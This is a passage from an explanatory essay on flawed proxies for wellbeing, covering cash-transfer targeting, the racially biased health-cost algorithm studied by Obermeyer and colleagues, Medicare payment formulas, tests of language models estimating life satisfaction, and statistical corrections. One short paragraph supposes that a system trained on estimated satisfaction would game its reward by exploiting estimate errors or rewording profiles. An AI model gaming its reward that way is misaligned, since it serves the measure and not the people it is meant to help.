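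Another option is to run more than one programme. Haushofer and colleagues suggest giving cash to the people who gain most from it, with a second programme that either removes the barriers holding back the most deprived or supports them for longer. This would answer much of the objection, but only if a government ran both programmes, because the first alone would leave many of the poorest with nothing.

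Choosing by need can still reach these people. Oxford Policy Management found that the second phase of Kenya's Hunger Safety Net Programme fell short of its target for reaching the poorest tenth of the country by consumption. But the programme reached households affected by disability about as well as it reached those poor in money terms, and it was somewhat better at reaching households deprived in several areas, such as health, education and housing.

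### Evidence from other programmes

The Niger experiment showed no such trade-off, since the households selected by proxy means test had the largest early gains in food security. In Malawi, according to Haushofer and colleagues, village chiefs tended to give subsidised farm inputs to households that could use them more productively than those a proxy means test would have selected. The type of help may explain part of this difference. Fertiliser is little use to someone without the land or labour to use it, while almost anyone can spend cash on food.

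Some governments may already value both need and impact. Haushofer and colleagues cite a study that inferred both priorities from the choice of recipients in Mexico's Progresa programme. *Who Is Prioritized?* (2026) examines the same question for Dibao, China's minimum income programme, by comparing households' current need with their predicted gains.

Niehaus later co-wrote *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), which returns to targeting by need. The paper notes that predicting average consumption and then paying everyone below a cut-off has no obvious formal link to minimising any loss of welfare, and it proposes training the payment rule on the poverty goal itself. To do this, it assumes that a transfer leaves a household's other consumption unchanged, so a $100 transfer always raises consumption by $100. This assumption rules out the differences in impact that the Kenyan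 study was designed to measure. The paper acknowledges that, in practice, transfers tend to increase work and earnings from other sources.

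## Health spending used as a measure of health need

Many American health systems select patients for extra care by ranking them on predicted need, assuming that the neediest will gain most. One of these rankings is the best-documented case of a money measure being used in place of need. It uses health spending instead of income, so a higher figure is meant to indicate greater need rather than less. But spending, like income, depends partly on things other than need, and the resulting error is worse for some groups than for others.

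*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the ranking using a commercial algorithm's scores, inputs and training target, along with the later health of the patients it scored. Outside researchers rarely get this data. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers applied tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

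### Choosing patients for extra care

The algorithm helped select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex health needs a dedicated team of nurses and extra primary care appointments. The hospital in the study automatically marked patients who scored above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th, it sent their doctors background information and asked whether the programme would help.

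The algorithm scored patients using the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. It did not use race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

Spending was a reasonable choice for several reasons. One aim of the programme was to save money, and patients with the highest future costs might offer the largest savings. Sicker people also tend to need and receive more care. Obermeyer told Scientific American that cost summarises a person's health needs efficiently, appears in many datasets and needs no cleaning. Using cost was also standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

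The argument from savings is weaker than it looks, though. Obermeyer and colleagues cite evidence that these programmes do not lower costs overall. The programmes mainly prevent sudden deteriorations that lead to hospital stays, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A patient whose high costs were unavoidable, such as the cost of a planned operation, may gain little from them.

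### Sicker at the same score

The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White insured primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The researchers compared patients with the same risk score by counting their active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, in the year the score was meant to predict.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Test results also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. The gap in a standard blood sugar measure was 0.6 percentage points, which earlier research links to a 30% difference in the risk of death.

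Black patients made up 17.7% of those scoring above the 97th percentile. The researchers estimated that this share would be 46.5% if Black and White patients with the same score were equally healthy. To get this figure, they repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

A better algorithm would not achieve the often-quoted 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses recorded in the year being predicted, which no model has in advance. It also replaced healthier patients only with Black patients from below the threshold, although some White patients there were presumably just as ill. The researchers got a more realistic estimate of what changing the target could do when they trained a model to predict chronic conditions. Black patients made up 26.7% of its highest-risk group.

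Black patients were over-represented among those the algorithm selected, making up 17.7% of that group but 11.9% of the sample, so a simple headcount would have missed the problem. They were also much sicker on average, and the algorithm did not account for this enough.

### Accurate about cost, wrong about need

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the score with a form of calibration. If R is the risk score and Y is an outcome, the score is unbiased for that outcome when

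E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

meaning that Black and White patients with the same score have the same average outcome. When Y was the number of chronic conditions, the two sides differed widely. When Y was cost, they were nearly equal. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Judged by what it was trained to do, the algorithm treated the two groups almost identically.

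Both results can be true because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. The gap was still $1,144 among patients with the same specific illnesses.

A made-up example shows how a gap in spending becomes a gap in health. Suppose White patients cost $4,000 a year per chronic condition, and Black patients with the same number of conditions cost $1,800 less in total. A White patient with three conditions costs $12,000. A Black patient who also costs $12,000 has (12,000 + 1,800) / 4,000 = 3.45 conditions. A model that predicts cost perfectly gives both patients the same score, even though the Black patient is sicker.

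Leaving out race did not prevent this, because the inputs included past procedures and costs. Patients who had received less care in one year tended to have lower predicted costs for the next.

The spending gap is easy to overlook in averages because Black patients cost 12% more per year than White patients overall ($8,442 against $7,540), but they had 58% more active illnesses. They also had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that more of their care came late.

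The study does not establish why spending differed. Poverty can keep insured people from getting care if they live far from a clinic, lack transport or cannot leave work. Race can also affect care directly, through discrimination by doctors or distrust of the health system. In a randomized trial cited in the study, Black patients assigned to Black doctors took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. Whichever cause matters more, the training target understates the health needs of patients who receive less care.

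Doctors also influenced enrolment, so they might have corrected the ranking. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been drawn at random from those with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors redressed a small part of the bias, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.83).

### Three training targets

To measure how much the choice of target mattered, the researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data, again without race. The first predicted total cost, the second predicted avoidable cost (spending on emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions active in the following year. They tested the models on the one-third of the data they had not used for training.

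The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest. The middle columns give that group's share of all costs and illnesses among the patients tested.

| Training target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

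Each model did best on its own target. Obermeyer and colleagues stress how similar the middle columns are, since any of the three models could seem like a sensible way to predict who needs help. But the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last.

Switching from total cost to chronic conditions captures 41% more illness but 27% less spending, so a health system concerned only with its budget would have a reason to resist the change. Avoidable cost looks like a good compromise for a programme meant to keep people out of hospital. It still measures spending, but it captures more avoidable spending than the other measures and raises the share of Black patients by half. The original algorithm's problem was therefore partly that it counted the wrong spending.

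The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. The two teams then kept the inputs and the training method but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

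This is strong evidence that the target caused most of the gap, because little else changed. It is weaker evidence that the new score was fair, because the check counted chronic conditions, and a model trained partly on health should do better on such a measure.

### Recorded illness is also a proxy

A chronic condition enters the data only after a clinician diagnoses it, so poor access to care can lower the number of recorded conditions as well as spending. Suppose two groups of patients each have five conditions on average, but doctors have recorded 90% of them in one group and 80% in the other. The recorded averages are then 4.5 and 4.0, and a model trained on those counts will rank the second group as healthier. This is the same label bias that arises with spending, though probably smaller.

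*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) lists barriers to access and underdiagnosis from substandard care among the standard faults of medical training data. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine*, a 2026 review, adds that diagnoses depend on doctors' judgement and local resources as well as disease.

In the 2019 study, Black patients had fewer outpatient visits per year than White patients (4.31 versus 4.94), which would give doctors fewer chances to notice a slow-moving illness. But they had more emergency visits and spent more days in hospital, where doctors also make diagnoses. If the net effect was underdiagnosis, then the 26.3% figure understates how much sicker Black patients were at a given score, and the retrained models corrected only part of the gap. The blood tests support the main finding because their results do not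 depend on a doctor's opinion, although someone still has to order them.

Coston and colleagues point out that researchers often validate a measure by comparing it with a second one, which may have similar limitations. In *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020) prefer to combine several proxies for health need, because removing racial bias from one new proxy does not guarantee its absence from others.

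A count of conditions is also a crude measure of need. It gives mild thyroid disease the same weight as heart failure, and it omits pain, disability and whether anyone at home can help. The study also did not estimate how much the programme would help each patient, and as with the Kenyan grants, the neediest may not gain most. An extra nurse may come too late to help a patient with six conditions but could help one with two whose diabetes is about to get out of control.

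### Checking for a wrong target

Later research has looked for ways to catch this kind of error before a health system adopts a score. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reexamined the three targets using AEquity, a method that compares how easily a model can learn from each group's data. The paper reports that a sample of only 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, was enough to identify the least biased target. If that holds elsewhere, a hospital could use a small sample to compare targets before building a model, though the method can only identify a better target if one is among the options.

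*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes a test of whether a model predicts what its designers intended. A model can meet the usual criteria for fairness between groups and still predict the wrong quantity, as the cost algorithm did. If a model fails the test, its designers should reconsider how they formulated the problem, even if the model passed their fairness checks. Passing is less informative, because the test is built to expose bad targets and cannot prove that a target is good.

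Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also revisited the case, but varied the inputs instead of the target.

### Regulators and developers since 2019

The figures above describe patients from more than a decade ago, and the manufacturer was already working on a new version when the study appeared. The study did not name the product, but Government Technology identified it as Impact Pro, sold by UnitedHealth Group, and quoted a letter from two New York regulators telling the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. UnitedHealth defended the product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). Another developer, Milliman (2020), began testing its own risk scores for the same bias.

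In 2024, the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a regulation under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025) explains how the regulation applies to tools that support decisions about care. Hospitals and insurers must not discriminate through such tools. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce any risk of discrimination from them.

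This second duty, to identify tools, is poorly suited to the 2019 case because it does not mention a tool's target, which is where the error was. A hospital would have had to list the algorithm because it used age and sex, but a hospital looking for racial bias would have found no race among the inputs. The algorithm would also have passed one of the office's suggested tests, which checks whether a tool's output varies with its measurement of race. The office does recommend reading published research, and it considers whether a hospital had notice of a problem, so a hospital that still uses a score trained on costs would have little excuse for not knowing about the error.

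HHS said in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the regulation's protections on race, age and disability, after a court struck down its provisions on gender identity. The department's separate regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act had also prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. HHS removed that liability in July 2026 and will now treat statistical disparities only as possible evidence of intent. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* notes that the change applies only to Title VI, and that individuals had been unable to sue over such effects under that law since 2001.

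This change affects cases like the cost algorithm, whose racial gap arose from a convenient target and required no intent. HHS argued that the old provisions encouraged organisations to make decisions by race to avoid trouble. That concern doesn't apply to the repair tested in 2019, which changed the target and kept race out of the inputs. But discovering the problem required comparing patients by race, and hospitals now have less legal reason to do that.

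Hospitals may also get less information from developers, and a hospital that does not know what a score was trained to predict cannot judge whether the target suits its purpose. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that companies selling certified health software must supply detailed information about any predictive tools in it. ASTP/ONC, the HHS office in charge of health technology, has proposed dropping this "model card" requirement. Its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* presents the wider package of cuts as a way to reduce costs for developers and health providers.

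### Medicare payments still follow past spending

Spending remains the target in Medicare Advantage, a much larger system. This private alternative to the public insurance programme for older Americans costs more than $450 billion a year. The government pays each insurer a fixed amount per member, adjusted for age, diagnoses and other traits using a regression that predicts spending from historical records in traditional Medicare.

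Predicting cost makes more sense in risk adjustment than in the 2019 case, because the payments to insurers have to cover the cost of care. Without the adjustment, insurers would profit by attracting healthy members and avoiding sick ones. But if a group has received too little care in the past, the formula bases insurers' payments on that low spending as if it were the right amount.

Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025) tested two corrections on data from more than 4.3 million people. Both start by setting a fair spending target for each racial or ethnic group. If a group's care has cost $9,000 a year per person and the target is $10,000, constrained regression changes what the formula pays for particular health conditions so that the group's average payment reaches $10,000. Post-processing keeps the formula and adjusts its predictions afterwards. Both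 methods met their targets without reducing the predictions' overall accuracy. The brief favours constrained regression because higher payments for a condition could benefit anyone who has it.

Adding race to the regression could make matters worse, because the formula would then incorporate the lower spending directly. The corrections avoid this, but they depend on the chosen target, and spending records cannot show what a group's care would have cost with equal access. The extra money would also go to insurers, who might not spend it on the intended patients. The brief therefore calls for other policies alongside any change to the formula.

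## Language models asked to estimate life satisfaction

Governments rely on money measures partly because they have few records of how people's lives are going. Surveys can collect this information directly, but they are expensive, and many poor countries seldom run them. Language models have learned from an enormous amount of writing about work, illness, marriage and money, so they could perhaps fill this gap by estimating people's life satisfaction from descriptions of them. *Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025) tested this on people who had already reported their own life satisfaction.

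### Profiles of 64,000 people

The researchers took 1,000 random respondents from each of 64 countries in the 2017–2022 round of the World Values Survey. They used up to 46 of each person's answers to write a short profile, including age, schooling, income, health, religion, trust in government and how much freedom the person felt they had. They then asked four models to rate each person's life satisfaction from 0 to 10, without giving them the real ratings.

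For comparison, the researchers fitted two ordinary regressions to the real ratings of 80% of respondents and tested every method on the other 20%. The regressions were off by 1.37 points on average, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B by 1.57, and Gemma 3 27B by 1.80. Claude 3.5 Haiku's average error was between 1.57 and 1.80.

An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues, 2025), gives the average and spread of the ratings.

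| Source of ratings | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| People themselves | 7.01 | 2.28 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6.93 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.34 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.95 | 1.07 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.00 | 1.19 |

If the real ratings followed a bell curve, guessing the average for everyone would give a mean error of about 1.82. Compared with that rough baseline, the regressions reduced the error by a quarter, the best language models by a seventh, and Gemma by almost nothing, largely because its ratings were a full point too low.

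The comparison somewhat disadvantages the language models. The survey's scale starts at 1, while the prompt's scale started at 0, which could account for a little of their error. The regressions were also fitted to about 51,000 real ratings, including some from every country in the test. A language model would be most useful in a country without a survey, where no such ratings exist. A fairer test would fit the regression to 63 countries and apply it to the one left out.

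All the methods made their largest errors for people who rated their lives at 4 or below, and the language models made larger errors there than the other methods. Some of this error is unavoidable because predictions bunch towards the middle, as they do in a proxy means test. Very dissatisfied people therefore look more satisfied than they are, although they are the people an aid programme most needs to identify.

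An estimate is also limited to the information in a person's profile, however good the model is. If a government knows only people's incomes and the model predicts higher satisfaction at higher incomes, ranking people by estimated satisfaction gives the same order as ranking them by income. The profiles in this study were much more detailed, but collecting answers about health, hunger and freedom takes an interview, and the interviewer could ask about life satisfaction directly.

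### The same income slope everywhere

Survey respondents place their household on one of ten steps, from the lowest incomes in their country to the highest. Among people who were otherwise alike, reported satisfaction rose steeply between the second step and the tenth, but all four models predicted a smaller rise.

The researchers also split the countries at the median of the Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy. The real slope was steeper in the less developed half, where extra income presumably meets more urgent needs. The models predicted almost the same slope in both halves, which was too shallow for the less developed countries and too steep for the more developed ones.

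This could misdirect aid between countries. In an invented example, two countries have equal populations spread evenly over the ten steps, and average satisfaction at step 5 is 6 in both. Each step up raises average satisfaction by 0.35 points in the poorer country and 0.15 in the richer one, but the model uses 0.25 for both.

| Income step | Poorer country, real | Richer country, real | Model, either country |
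|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.60 | 5.40 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 4.95 | 5.55 | 5.25 |
| 3 | 5.30 | 5.70 | 5.50 |
| 4 | 5.65 | 5.85 | 5.75 |

Suppose a programme can pay four of the twenty groups. It would choose steps 1 to 3 in the poorer country and step 1 in the richer one if it used real satisfaction, but steps 1 and 2 in both if it used the model's estimates. Using the estimates would reduce the poorer country's share of the money from three-quarters to a half.

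The models also understated the differences in overall satisfaction between countries. After adjusting for personal circumstances, actual differences from the United States ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points. The models mostly predicted differences of less than half a point, even though each profile named the person's country. Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe had the lowest actual scores, but the models predicted that they would be only slightly below average.

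In the example, if people in the poorer country are 2 points less satisfied at every step, all four payments should go there. A model that underestimates the gap at 0.4 points would still send one to the richer country.

It is less clear that aid should follow every national difference in reported satisfaction. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru report more satisfaction than their circumstances would suggest, so ranking people for aid by their real answers would put a poor Peruvian behind an equally poor person elsewhere. Pataranutaporn and colleagues regard such differences as genuine because they recur across surveys, but a lasting national habit of giving high scores would also recur. Sen's objection to satisfaction as a standard applies even if the scores are sincere.

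### Too much weight on schooling and illness

Underestimating how much satisfaction rises with income can distort a model's ranking of people within a country when it weighs income against other traits, but not when it ranks them by income alone. The models also misjudged several of those other traits. They exaggerated how much unemployment and poor health lower satisfaction, and gave too little weight to people's sense of freedom and too much to how important people considered democracy. All except Claude also predicted that satisfaction rises strongly with education, although the real relation is weak among people with similar incomes, jobs and family situations.

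A poor graduate would therefore look too satisfied to need help. A language model would rate ill people as less satisfied than they say they are, whereas an income ranking tends to rate them as better off than they are. A government might be glad to give ill people extra priority, but it should decide how much, rather than let a model's error determine the amount.

The models' errors were larger in countries with lower incomes, less internet access and more inequality. Pataranutaporn and colleagues attribute this to training text that comes mostly from rich, English-speaking places. That is plausible, but a correlation across 64 countries can't establish it. Poorer people's ratings also vary more, which makes them harder for any method to predict.

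### Unicorns, dinosaurs and an added fact

To find out how the models generalise, the researchers invented traits that no training text could have linked to life satisfaction. They generated fake research papers in which, for example, people who listened to unicorn voices were more satisfied and people with a dinosaur companion were less satisfied. They put these papers in the prompt and asked the models to rate real survey profiles with one invented trait added. The added trait was either one of the two from the papers or one of five with wording between those two, such as keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

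The ratings from GPT, Gemma and Llama shifted gradually along this series, even for the five traits the papers never mentioned. The pattern reversed when the researchers swapped which trait the papers called beneficial, and it did not appear with papers about unrelated inventions. Claude's ratings moved in the same direction, but too little to distinguish from chance.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that the models rely on similar wording when they should rely on evidence about people's lives. The experiment shows that wording can drive the estimates. It is weaker evidence that wording caused the errors about income and education, because the models had no other information when judging a pet dragon. A person given the same fake papers might also guess by resemblance.

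A further experiment tried to correct Claude's overestimates of life satisfaction in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe, where it had rated people as about as satisfied as similar Americans, or more so. The researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying that sub-Saharan countries tend to report lower satisfaction than many other regions. Claude's estimates for all four countries then fell significantly below those for the United States. The added sentence removed a substantial part of the error but not all of it, and also changed estimates for Latin America and other places it did not mention.

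The fix also depends on existing survey data. A regional average can lower the estimates for Ethiopia and Nigeria together, but it doesn't show how the two countries differ or which Ethiopians are least satisfied.

### Tests of newer models

The four models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025 and were not the strongest available even then. In *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion*, Powdthavee (2026), one of the researchers, tested six newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 93,901 people from 66 countries. People's actual satisfaction rose by 0.217 points per income step, while the models' estimates rose by 0.239 to 0.284, so the slope was now slightly too steep.

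This doesn't prove that the old problem has gone. The 2025 study compared people who were alike in other respects, while these slopes also include the effects of everything that tends to accompany a higher income, such as a better job. When Powdthavee changed only the income step in a profile, Claude's estimate rose by 0.154 per step, well below its overall slope of 0.262. The slopes pool all the countries, so they can't show whether the newer models still treat rich and poor countries alike. The profiles also left out self-rated health, one of the main things that income doesn't capture.

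The newer models still understated how much people differ in life satisfaction. Among people on the same income step, the spread of the models' estimates was 24% to 60% too small. Any method of prediction tends to narrow the spread, but a ministry could not use such estimates to count the people in serious distress. Powdthavee found that the models' estimates of how many people score 3 or below were often wrong. The models were better at showing which income steps those people are concentrated on.

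Other recent tests disagree about how far newer models can stand in for people. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, only basic demographic details and asked them to simulate answers to questions about values and social attitudes. On the World Values Survey questions, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than looking up the usual answer for people with the same demographics. The models also exaggerated differences between groups. Using the simulated answers to decide which group to target would have led to the wrong choice in half of the American cases and most of the international ones, and larger models were no better.

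*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result for a different task. Americans read pairs of invented life stories that varied in income, length of life and other circumstances, and chose the life they would prefer. Two people shown the same pair agreed 61% of the time. GPT-5.4's choice matched a given person's about 66% of the time, or 68% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Without written reasoning, the rates at which it traded income against longevity and against hardship at work were within 50% of those implied by people's choices. GPT-4o mini, one of the models in the 64-country study, did worse, so that study probably understates what current models can do.

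The life stories test what a typical American wants, but an aid programme needs to know how a particular person is doing. When Abdel Haq and colleagues told GPT-5.4 about each respondent's age, family and attitudes, its predictions hardly improved. A model like this might help a government decide how much weight to give health relative to income, but it would be much less useful for finding people in poor health.

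Training a language model on real survey answers can also improve its estimates, but this requires an existing survey. *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025) did this with data from 19,000 people in Denmark. The language models classified 93.74% of people correctly, and ordinary machine learning classified 93.80%. Both scored only about 73% on a measure that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, which suggests that they missed many of the dissatisfied minority.

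### Uses in research, policy and training

Pataranutaporn and colleagues wrote in late 2025 that nobody was yet using language models to predict wellbeing on a global scale, and they advised against replacing people's own reports with predictions. Researchers do use language models to estimate the wellbeing of whole areas from social media. *The Human Flourishing Geographic Index* (2025) uses 2.6 billion tweets to cover American counties. *Feeling Left Behind?* (2026), which applies the index to disadvantaged regions of Europe, explains that a small language model labels each tweet as a low, medium or high expression of qualities such as life satisfaction or trust, and skips any quality the tweet doesn't express. *Two Americas of Well-Being* (2025) uses the index to compare rural and urban areas, and finds more life satisfaction in rural tweets and more happiness in urban ones.

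These estimates can differ from what people report in surveys. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (Iacus, Porro and Qi, 2026) compared the index with the World Values Survey in 30 countries. For mental and subjective wellbeing, the correlation was 0.25, and the data were compatible with no relation. For religion it was 0.58, so the method can match a survey more closely on some subjects. People who post publicly with their location switched on are an unusual group, and they choose what to share. National income would probably be a better guide to a country's wellbeing than its tweets, because it tracks average life evaluation closely across countries.

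The closest practice in government is simulating public opinion. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that public institutions increasingly use AI to anticipate, for instance, how rural voters might react to climate legislation. These simulations estimate people's views of a policy, which are little evidence of how their lives are going. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* that simulated survey answers are often biased, and study how to correct them with answers from real people.

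Developers have also begun to train models on simulated satisfaction, but so far only on satisfaction with a chatbot's answers. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), a model simulates the user and supplies the reward for training an assistant. In one version of *LLM Economist*, the simulated tax planner's reward also depended on workers' satisfaction, but this was mostly satisfaction with their taxes.

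Estimated life satisfaction would be riskier as a training target than as a one-off measure, because training would reward a system for exploiting errors in the estimates. If the language model gave education too much weight, for example, extra schooling would look better than a cash grant that did more for people's satisfaction. The system could also raise its reward by changing how profiles describe people without changing their lives.

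## Ways of correcting the proxy

A ministry with only a flawed measure of wellbeing can still try to correct it. Researchers have proposed combining several measures, removing misleading inputs, inferring priorities from past decisions, training on votes, and adding social welfare to the training objective. All of these methods require some information about wellbeing that the original data don't contain.

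### Several measures of one hidden quantity

A latent variable model treats several recorded measures as signs of one quantity that nobody has recorded. If H is the hidden quantity and Yⱼ is one of the measures, the simplest version is

Yⱼ = aⱼ + bⱼH + eⱼ,

where bⱼ is how strongly the measure follows H, and the errors eⱼ are independent of one another. Independent errors partly cancel out. If four measures on the same scale each have an error with a standard deviation of 10, the error in their average has a standard deviation of 5.

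Boeschoten and colleagues applied this idea to the American hospital data in which spending had served as a measure of health need. They treated a patient's health as a hidden quantity with eight measurable signs: total cost, avoidable cost, the number of active chronic conditions, and test results for blood pressure, diabetes, anaemia, kidney function and cholesterol. The model predicted health from the previous year's records. They included race when they fitted the model, then gave every patient the same value for race when they computed the scores, so patients who differed only in race got the same score.

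Using race in this way while still predicting cost did little, and Black patients remained sicker than White patients with the same score. Predicting the hidden health variable narrowed the gap much more. According to the paper's summary, this removed the unfairness, but in the main text the problem is described as "largely" solved. The second description is safer, since the paper shows the remaining gap only in a graph.

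The researchers also estimated how much each measure differed between Black and White patients with the same hidden health. White patients' care cost 21.9% more. The count of chronic conditions, which had looked like a better target than cost, also differed strongly by race, while avoidable cost differed little. If the main text gives the direction of these differences correctly, doctors had recorded fewer conditions in Black patients than in equally healthy White patients. A note under the results table gives the opposite direction, but the main text's version fits the blood tests in the original study.

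The method is weakest where the measures share an error. For example, poor access to care lowers both spending and the number of diagnoses. If all four measures in the example above understate a group's need by 10 points, their average does too. The check on the hospital scores was also partly circular, because the researchers judged the scores by chronic conditions, one of the eight measures that defined the hidden variable.

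Wellbeing may not be a single quantity either. In Togo, cash improved food security and mental health but left the proxy means test score unchanged. A model with one hidden quantity could not represent that result, because it would have to treat either the gains or the unchanged score as error. And if most of the measures record possessions, the hidden quantity will be close to wealth, even if its designer calls it wellbeing.

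### When an extra input does harm

A simpler correction keeps the flawed target but removes some of the inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues base their rule for leaving out inputs on a theorem. Let M be the money measure, W wellbeing, X the inputs already in the model and Z a possible extra input. The simple model predicts s = E[M | X], and the full model predicts f = E[M | X, Z]. Written in an equivalent form, the theorem gives the change in average squared error from adding Z:

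E[(f − W)²] − E[(s − W)²] = E[Var(f | X)] − 2E[Cov(f, W | X)].

The first term on the right, which is never negative, measures how much Z spreads out the predictions for people with the same X. The covariance is positive if the predictions are higher where wellbeing is higher. If the covariance is zero or negative, any change that Z makes to the predictions increases the error.

Suppose that half the people with the same X are disabled and have higher recorded consumption because they pay for care.

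| | Wellbeing | Recorded consumption | Prediction without disability | Prediction with disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled | 45 | 60 | 55 | 60 |
| Not disabled | 50 | 50 | 55 | 50 |

When the models are used to predict wellbeing, the simple model has squared errors of 100 and 25, an average of 62.5. The full model has squared errors of 225 and 0, an average of 112.5. The theorem gives the same increase of 50, since the variance is 25 and the covariance is −12.5. Yet the full model predicts consumption perfectly, so it would score better on the usual accuracy test.

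Adding an input can increase the error even if it correctly identifies which group has higher wellbeing. With two groups of equal size, as here, it reduces the error only if the gap in wellbeing is more than half the gap in the money measure. If car owners consume 10 points more but have only 4 points more wellbeing, adding car ownership raises the average squared error by 25 − 20 = 5. It could still improve a ranking, because the theorem concerns the size of errors, not the order of people.

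The formula also shows why more inputs help when the money measure equals wellbeing plus independent noise. Any gap in M that Z predicts is then also a gap in W, so the covariance equals the variance, and the right-hand side becomes −E[Var(f | X)]. Adding an input therefore never increases the error, given enough data to fit the model.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data, released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict the next year's cost. One used 150 inputs, including demographics and past spending, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. This is a good result for a change that needs no new data, but where a hospital has the records, predicting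 chronic conditions instead of cost deals with the error more directly.

The covariance depends on W, which is missing from the data. In another test, on 25,918 people arrested for felonies in one US county, the researchers had to simulate who would commit another offence. Whether the place of arrest improved the predictions depended on how they assumed heavy policing was related to crime. They suggest recording the true outcome for a small sample, which could be enough to compare sets of inputs even if it is too small to train a model. An aid programme could do this by asking some of its applicants about hunger or life satisfaction before choosing a formula.

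Removing an input also discards whatever true information it contained. Mikhaeil and colleagues instead keep the input and model how the error arises. For their diabetes example, they used outside research showing that 29% of uninsured diabetics had no diagnosis, compared with 16% of insured ones. If 7.1% of uninsured people and 8.4% of insured people have a diagnosis, dividing each figure by the share of cases that doctors find (71% and 84%) gives an estimated diabetes rate of 10% in both groups. The actual model is more elaborate and assumes that an uninsured person's illness must be more severe before a doctor diagnoses it. It predicted diabetes, as judged by measured blood sugar, better than ordinary regression did, whether or not the regression included insurance as an input.

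The correction depends on how accurate the outside knowledge is. In a simulation of arrests and crime, the same approach did almost as well as a model trained on the true outcomes, but the researchers had given it assumptions close to the truth. When they gave it a wrong assumption about how crime varied with policing, its errors again differed between neighbourhoods. Researchers can use blood tests to find out how many cases of diabetes doctors miss, but they have no similar test for how far consumption overstates a disabled person's wellbeing. The European estimates of disability costs would at least be a better starting point than assuming there are none.

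### The values implied by a programme's choices

A programme may put one group first because it values that group more, or because the group gains more from the help. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, separate the two explanations. They write the welfare gain from helping household i as

ΔSᵢ = μᵢ(Δcᵢ + λ₁Δaᵢ + λ₂Δhᵢ + C).

Here Δcᵢ is the change in the logarithm of consumption, Δaᵢ is the change in school days missed and Δhᵢ is the change in children's sick days. The λs convert days into consumption, so they should be negative if missed school and sickness are bad. C is the value of including a household regardless of any measured effect, and μᵢ is the weight on that kind of household.

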